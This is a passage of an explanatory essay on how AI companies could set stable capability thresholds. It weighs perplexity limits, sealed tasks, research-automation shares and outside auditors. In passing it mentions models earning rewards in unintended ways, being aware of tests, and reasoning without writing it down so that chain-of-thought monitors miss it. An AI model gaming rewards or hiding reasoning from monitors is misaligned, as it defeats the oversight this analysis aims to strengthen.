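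Much of the harm from keeping a bad threshold is reversible, because a company can remove an unnecessary filter in a day. Losing the lead to a less careful rival may not be, which is why Anthropic gives it so much weight. But that risk arises mainly when a threshold requires a company to stop, and much less when it requires better monitoring or a public report.

Abandoning a good threshold delays safeguards. Suppose they take six months to build, and a revision delays the trigger for building them by four months. If the ability was already dangerous at the old threshold, a company that stops releasing models at the new threshold until the safeguards are ready exposes the public to that danger for four months. A company that keeps releasing models while it builds the safeguards exposes the public for ten months. If someone steals a model's weights during that time, later safeguards can't recover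 them.

Revisions can also damage cooperation between developers. If three companies will each strengthen their safeguards only if they believe the promises of the other two, all three will act only if six judgements are favourable. If each judgement has an independent 80 per cent chance of being favourable, all six will be favourable about 26 per cent of the time. If unexplained revisions reduce each chance to 60 per cent, that figure falls to about 5 per cent. Real judgements would influence one another, so these figures are only illustrative, but a modest loss of trust can still prevent an agreement that all three companies want.

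Refusing to revise a threshold can harm cooperation too, since rivals are unlikely to copy one that everyone knows is misplaced. A company can avoid both problems by announcing the change early and publishing verdicts under both the old and new wordings for a while. Rivals could then see whether the new threshold had allowed a model that the old one would have stopped.

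## What would a threshold that stays still look like?

A threshold stays still if the same model would get the same verdict in 2026 and in 2030. Few of the thresholds AI companies have written pass this test. A limit on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, comes much closer to passing. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed shared limits of this kind in November 2026.

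### How perplexity works

A language model reads a text one token at a time and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. To measure perplexity, researchers run the model on a text it has not seen and record the probability it gave to each token that did come next. If those probabilities are p₁ to p_N for a text of N tokens, then

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N,

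and perplexity is e raised to that power. Researchers also call log-perplexity "cross-entropy loss", or "pretraining loss" when they measure it after the first stage of training. Lower scores are better.

Suppose a model gives the four tokens in a text probabilities of 50, 25, 80 and 10 per cent. The negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39, 0.22 and 2.30, which average 1.15. The perplexity is e^1.15, or about 3.2, so the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing between three equally likely tokens each time.

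Small differences in the log score add up over a text. A model that scores 0.76 gives a typical 100-token passage a probability about 3 million (e¹⁵) times higher than one that scores 0.91.

A good predictor is also a good compressor, because it can give likely tokens shorter codes. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Pachocki argues that most of a modern model's intelligence comes from training a compressor on a huge amount of data. Prompting, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by reward) mainly use that intelligence, so he considers progress in compression the key to understanding progress in AI.

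### Pachocki's common limits

Pachocki published OpenAI's scores on a fixed sample of its own code, which it had kept out of training. The table lists the abilities he linked to each score, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. The middle column converts each score into the typical probability a model gave the correct token, assuming the scores use natural logarithms.

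| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | Abilities |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.80 | Above 45% | Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | 47% | Solutions to long-standing mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% | OpenAI expects new abilities but doesn't know which |

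He proposed that developers agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until they can better understand and monitor AI. He wants them to set a first limit, state what they must achieve before passing it, and eventually set further limits. He considers this urgent because AI could help produce an "avalanche" of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, and he doubts that monitoring would keep up.

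Perplexity has advantages as a measure. If OpenAI keeps the sample and method unchanged, GPT-4 will still score 0.91 in 2030. Measuring perplexity requires no human control group or judges, and it can still show progress after models have mastered ordinary tests. It also reflects better training methods, which a compute limit misses. That matters because most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations to train, according to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026).

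But Pachocki left out details it would need to work as a threshold. He did not say where the first limit should be or when it should take effect, as Infobae's *OpenAI propuso que las grandes empresas de IA acuerden límites comunes* (2026) points out. His example of a milestone for passing the limit is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. He did not explain how anyone would measure that milestone or who would verify it, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026).

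A company in a hurry could call any new monitor a successor to the old one. The condition for starting again would then be vague, even though the limit for stopping is an exact number. A more precise milestone might require a monitor to catch 99 of 100 acts of sabotage that testers planted, while raising false alarms on no more than 1 in 100 harmless tasks.

Perplexity is also an imprecise guide to danger. Pachocki acknowledges that nobody could easily have predicted which abilities would appear at which scores, and that OpenAI may not be testing for the ones that come next. The forum post *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares prediction scores to human reaction times, which are related to intelligence, but not linearly. A fall in the score from 0.80 to 0.75 could therefore add much more danger than a fall from 0.95 to 0.90, and developers might find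 out only afterwards.

### Altman and Brockman's evolving limits

On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on evolving limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman suggested Pachocki's perplexity as the measure, and said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

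An "evolving" limit could bring back the problem of moving thresholds, depending on when the companies choose each new limit. They could agree today on limits of 0.70, 0.65 and 0.60, and on the safeguards each requires. The limit in force would then change over time under a fixed rule. If they instead negotiated each limit as their models approached it, they would be deciding what counts as "adequate" with finished models waiting for release.

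The comparison with human ability could also move. In the earlier example of a security test, experts scored 40 per cent without AI and 65 per cent with last year's model. A rule that AI may exceed experts by up to 20 points would allow a score of 60 per cent if the experts are tested without AI, and 85 per cent if they are tested with last year's model. The higher limit would rise each time the experts got a better model.

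Perplexity doesn't solve this, because it compares a model with a text, not with people. A model that scores 0.70 might be far better than any human at mathematics and still worse than a professional at editing video. To limit how far AI exceeds people, the companies would need a separate way to convert perplexity scores into comparisons with named groups of humans.

*Being Against Handoverism*, by thezvi, discusses a post by the OpenAI researcher Boaz Barak, whose approach to keeping humans in control would require a cap on the rate of AI progress. By thezvi's account, Barak does not know a good way to set or implement such a cap.

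### Kaplan's objections

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve, praised OpenAI for sharing its data and offered to collaborate on shared measures. But he argued that loss has three drawbacks as a basis for a limit.

Most importantly, it doesn't capture reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches a model to solve problems, write code and act as an assistant. Kaplan compared OpenAI's published losses with scores on Anthropic's internal capability index. The Chinese news site IT之家 reports the figures in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*.

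| Model | Log-perplexity | Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, although o3 scored 12 points higher on the index. Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 had almost identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

These gaps are large. When Epoch AI launched the public version of the index, a 5-point increase corresponded roughly to a doubling of the length of task a model could complete. If that also holds for Anthropic's version, the 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 would mean that o3 can complete tasks about 20 times as long, with almost no change in perplexity.

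OpenAI's curve supports Kaplan. GPT-5.2 differed little from GPT-4 in perplexity despite coming out almost three years later, as thezvi observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. A limit of 0.90 agreed in 2023 would have allowed GPT-4o, o1 and o3, and so missed the arrival of models that reason at length.

Kaplan concludes that loss tends to give a lower bound on what a model can do, but not an upper bound. The forum post *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* notes that companies justify releases partly by putting an upper bound on risk. A high perplexity score can't provide that bound for a finished model.

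Kaplan also warned that developers could game the measure. A company facing a perplexity limit would want its model to look worse, and it could do this by changing how the model divides text into tokens. Suppose the negative logarithms for a file of 1 million bytes add up to 200,000. With tokens of four bytes each, the file has 250,000 tokens and the log-perplexity is 0.8. With tokens of five bytes, it has 200,000 tokens and the log-perplexity is 1.0, though the model predicts the file equally well. A limit of 0.9 would stop the first version and allow the second.

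Dividing by bytes removes this loophole, because both versions need about 0.29 bits per byte. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, suggested using bits per byte for future comparisons, according to thezvi. But a company could still worsen a model's score on a test made of code by keeping code out of pretraining and teaching it later.

Kaplan's remaining objection is that a limit on pretraining would encourage companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which can train a model to earn rewards in unintended ways. As evidence, he pointed to Anthropic's automated misalignment scores, where lower is better. They fell from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2 as the pretrained models got larger. This is weak evidence, because four models can differ in much more than size, and Kaplan cautioned that models' growing awareness of being tested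 complicates the comparison.

A limit could also lead to a sudden jump in progress later. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes Anthropic's concern that companies might spend the waiting time finding better ways to train models, then use them all at once when the limit rose.

### What each side accepts

Pachocki had already conceded part of Kaplan's case. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026), he acknowledged several weaknesses of perplexity, including that step-by-step reasoning makes a model more capable without lowering its score, that companies use different test data, and that nobody knows the lowest achievable score. He proposed combining perplexity with "other measurements", so Kaplan's objections count most heavily against using perplexity alone, which Pachocki did not propose.

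Kaplan called loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he described his evidence as preliminary and circumstantial, according to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026). He also accepted that stronger pretrained models can do more reasoning without writing it down, where a chain-of-thought monitor would miss it. This supports Pachocki on an important point, because perplexity may help show when the monitors that companies now depend on will stop working, even if it is a poor measure of overall ability.

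Kaplan would combine a capability index for finished models with tests of whether they can evade monitoring and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. But the rule for combining measures can matter more than the choice of measures. Suppose each of three independent tests catches a dangerous model 80 per cent of the time and wrongly flags a harmless one 10 per cent of the time. If one positive result is enough to trigger safeguards, the tests catch 99 per cent of dangerous models but wrongly flag 27 per cent of harmless ones. If all three must be positive, they catch only 51 per cent of dangerous models but wrongly flag just 0.1 per cent of harmless ones. Anthropic's current threshold for acceleration works more like the second rule, because all of its conditions must hold.

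Perplexity would be most useful as a one-way trigger. Developers would need safeguards if a model scored below the limit, but they could not treat a higher score as proof that the model was safe. They would also get the result before reinforcement learning had turned the model into a capable agent.

### Four tests for other designs

A good threshold must keep the same meaning over time, be strongly linked to danger, be hard to game, and rest on evidence that outsiders can check. The table applies these criteria to perplexity and three other kinds of evidence that could trigger safeguards.

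| Evidence | Stable meaning | Link to danger | Resistance to gaming | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on a fixed text | Strong | Weak | Weak on its own | Possible with a shared text |
| Comparison with a dated baseline | Strong | Depends on the task | Moderate | Harder each year |
| Sealed tasks | Strong | Strong if they resemble the threat | Strong until they leak | Easy for the testers, hard for the public |
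| AI's share of research | Weak | Fairly strong | Weak | Possible with access to company records |

Dated baselines become harder to reproduce over time, but some are easier to preserve than others. For example, a company can store a 2023 model and let people use it in a trial years later. A developer that expects to need a 2026 baseline should therefore keep today's models and tools working and record how people perform with them.

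### Sealed tasks

In a sealed test, an outside organisation writes a set of tasks, records once how well people do them, and keeps the tasks secret. Each new model attempts the same tasks, and the developer learns only the total score. Developers can't train on tasks they have never seen, and the standard stays the same as models improve. If the tasks come from a threat simulation, such as one where novices work through a safe version of an attack, a high score is also closely linked to danger.

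Saturation matters less for a sealed threshold than for an ordinary benchmark. If the testers promise in advance that a score of 50 out of 100 will trigger safeguards, the tasks have served their purpose once a model reaches 50, even if the next model scores 98. The testers may be tempted to replace the tasks shortly before a model reaches 50, but they could prevent this by committing to keep the tasks until then.

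OpenAI's code sample shows a benefit and a drawback of keeping test data secret. With OpenAI's permission, Microsoft tested its MAI-2 Base model on the same sample and got a log-perplexity of 0.819, close to that of the base model for GPT-5.6 Sol. The two companies could compare their models directly because they also used the same tokens. But Toby Ord, a philosopher, suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve results partly from how the company measured it. thezvi doubts this, though OpenAI admits the sample is small. Outsiders can't settle the question without seeing the text.

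Testers can let the public check that nobody has changed the tasks by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of the sealed file, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the file. Once the testers released the tasks, anyone could confirm that they were the originals. The fingerprint would not show whether the tasks were any good, so other experts would still need to inspect them in private.

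### Watching what AI does

A threshold can also depend on what AI is already doing. It could use Anthropic's research automation index, for example, which put Claude's share of the company's AI research at 26 per cent in August 2026. Lorica thinks this kind of measure, along with progress in monitoring, deserves at least as much attention as the usual measures of model performance.

The share of research tasks that AI leads is closely linked to automated AI research, but its meaning can change as AI adds new tasks of its own. Suppose a company has 100 research tasks a month and AI leads 26 of them. If AI then takes on 100 minor tasks that nobody would have done by hand, its share rises to 63 per cent (126 out of 200), although people still do all the work they did before.

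A company could also keep the figure below a threshold by naming a human leader for each task in name only. One remedy is to fix a list of research jobs and their weights in advance, and have an outsider check a random sample of the records. The list would become less representative as research changed, but a rise in the score would mean that AI had taken over work that people used to do.

Outcomes are also a late signal of risk. By the time AI leads half of a company's research, it has already had months to influence later models, so safeguards have to begin when its share is lower.

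### Where to put an early-warning line

An early-warning line is a lower level that gives a company time to prepare before a model reaches the dangerous one. To set it, the company needs to estimate how fast models are improving, how long the safeguards will take to build and how large the measurement error might be. In one simple version,

warning level = danger level − (monthly progress × months needed) − measurement error.

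Suppose the danger level is 200 on a capability index, models improve by 2 points a month, safeguards take six months to prepare, and the index has an error of 3 points. The warning line should be at 185. If progress doubles to 4 points a month, the line should move down to 173. A company that left it at 185 would have only three months to prepare.

The warning line ought to move even though the danger level stays fixed. The formula, written in advance, can lower the warning line when progress speeds up. A company should be slower to raise it again, because if a slowdown proves temporary, the higher line could leave the company without the time it needs.

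The calculation depends on a forecast, which can be badly wrong. Anthropic's automation index rose from 1 to 26 per cent in six months. If it kept rising by the same number of points each month, it would pass 50 per cent around February 2027. But the index also doubled every five or six weeks on average, and at that rate it would pass 50 per cent by early October 2026. A share can't keep doubling once it is that high, but these two reasonable forecasts from the same data still differ by about four months.

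### Who decides?

Even with a precise threshold, someone has to choose the test conditions, judge borderline results and decide how much uncertainty is acceptable. A company with a finished model has a stake in all of these decisions. METR's work at Anthropic showed the value of outside review, since METR found it plausible that the threshold had been crossed at a date for which the company had said it was not met.

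Both companies now support some form of outside assessment. Kaplan wants independent auditors inside AI companies to verify measurements of models that the public can't use. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, endorsed two California bills in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026). SB 813 would set up a process to designate independent organisations to assess AI risks, and AB 1405 would require AI auditors to register and meet independence and transparency requirements. Lehane also called for governments to set shared safety standards for when development should slow or stop.

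An auditor may have the right to measure a model without the power to declare that it has crossed a threshold. If the company can overrule the auditor, outside assessment mainly provides publicity. If the auditor's decision is final, its mistakes matter more. The auditor could delay a harmless model for months by misjudging it, or let a dangerous one through because it depends on the company for fees or access.

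Outside assessors can also grow used to stronger models. One way to detect this is to have them judge the same old model each year without knowing which model it is. If they said in 2026 that it gave significant help to novices, and in 2029 that it did not, their standard has probably moved.

Some rules avoid most of these judgements by setting a waiting period, which requires no estimate of how dangerous a model is. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic's chief executive wants Congress to make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to build the next one. Someone outside the company would still have to check when training ended and what the model did during the wait, or the company could report convenient dates.

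### A threshold for AI research, rewritten

The following version of Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research combines several of these designs. The dates for the earlier pace come from METR's study, and the other numbers are illustrative.

| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Task | Complete 100 sealed research projects, which an outside body selected from work finished by the end of 2026 |
| Actor | The company's strongest internal model, with its best tools, ten attempts per project and no human help |
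| Baseline | The original researchers' results, and the company's pace of progress from March 2024 to October 2025 |
| Level | Match the researchers on 50 projects, or double the earlier pace on a fixed capability index, whatever the cause |
| Early warning | Match them on 30 projects, or reach 1.5 times the earlier pace |
| Decision | An outside assessor decides within 30 days, and treats the threshold as crossed unless it can rule this out |
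| Changes | A looser version takes effect 12 months after publication, and the assessor publishes verdicts under both versions until then |

The projects would resemble those in CoBench, Anthropic's internal test, but the outside body could not remove any that earlier models had solved, so 50 would mean the same thing every year.

Under this wording, METR's measurement would have been enough to trigger the threshold, because its interval extended well above 2. Anthropic reached the same conclusion five days after METR published, but under the new wording that conclusion might have come by August. The company's private figures implied a factor of 1.97, and an outside assessor would probably have found that too close to 2 to rule out a crossing.

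If the true speed-up were only 1.3, which METR thought possible, the earlier trigger would require the company to add safeguards for a doubling that had not happened. The threshold would also count progress from more chips or better data. Safety teams would have less time whatever caused the acceleration, but some safeguards, such as close monitoring of AI researchers, would do little good if AI had not caused it.

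The rewritten version also drops the word "expect", which let Anthropic act in November on what it foresaw from future models. The early-warning line partly makes up for this, but a model that jumped from 25 projects to 60 would pass both lines at once. And because the projects come from work finished by 2026, they might not cover a new way of doing research that AI excels at.

Finally, the company would be unable to correct a mistake quickly. If its staff found in January that a harmless model could pass half the projects, they would have to keep the faulty threshold until the following January. With a new model every four months, they might have to apply expensive safeguards to three models that didn't need them.
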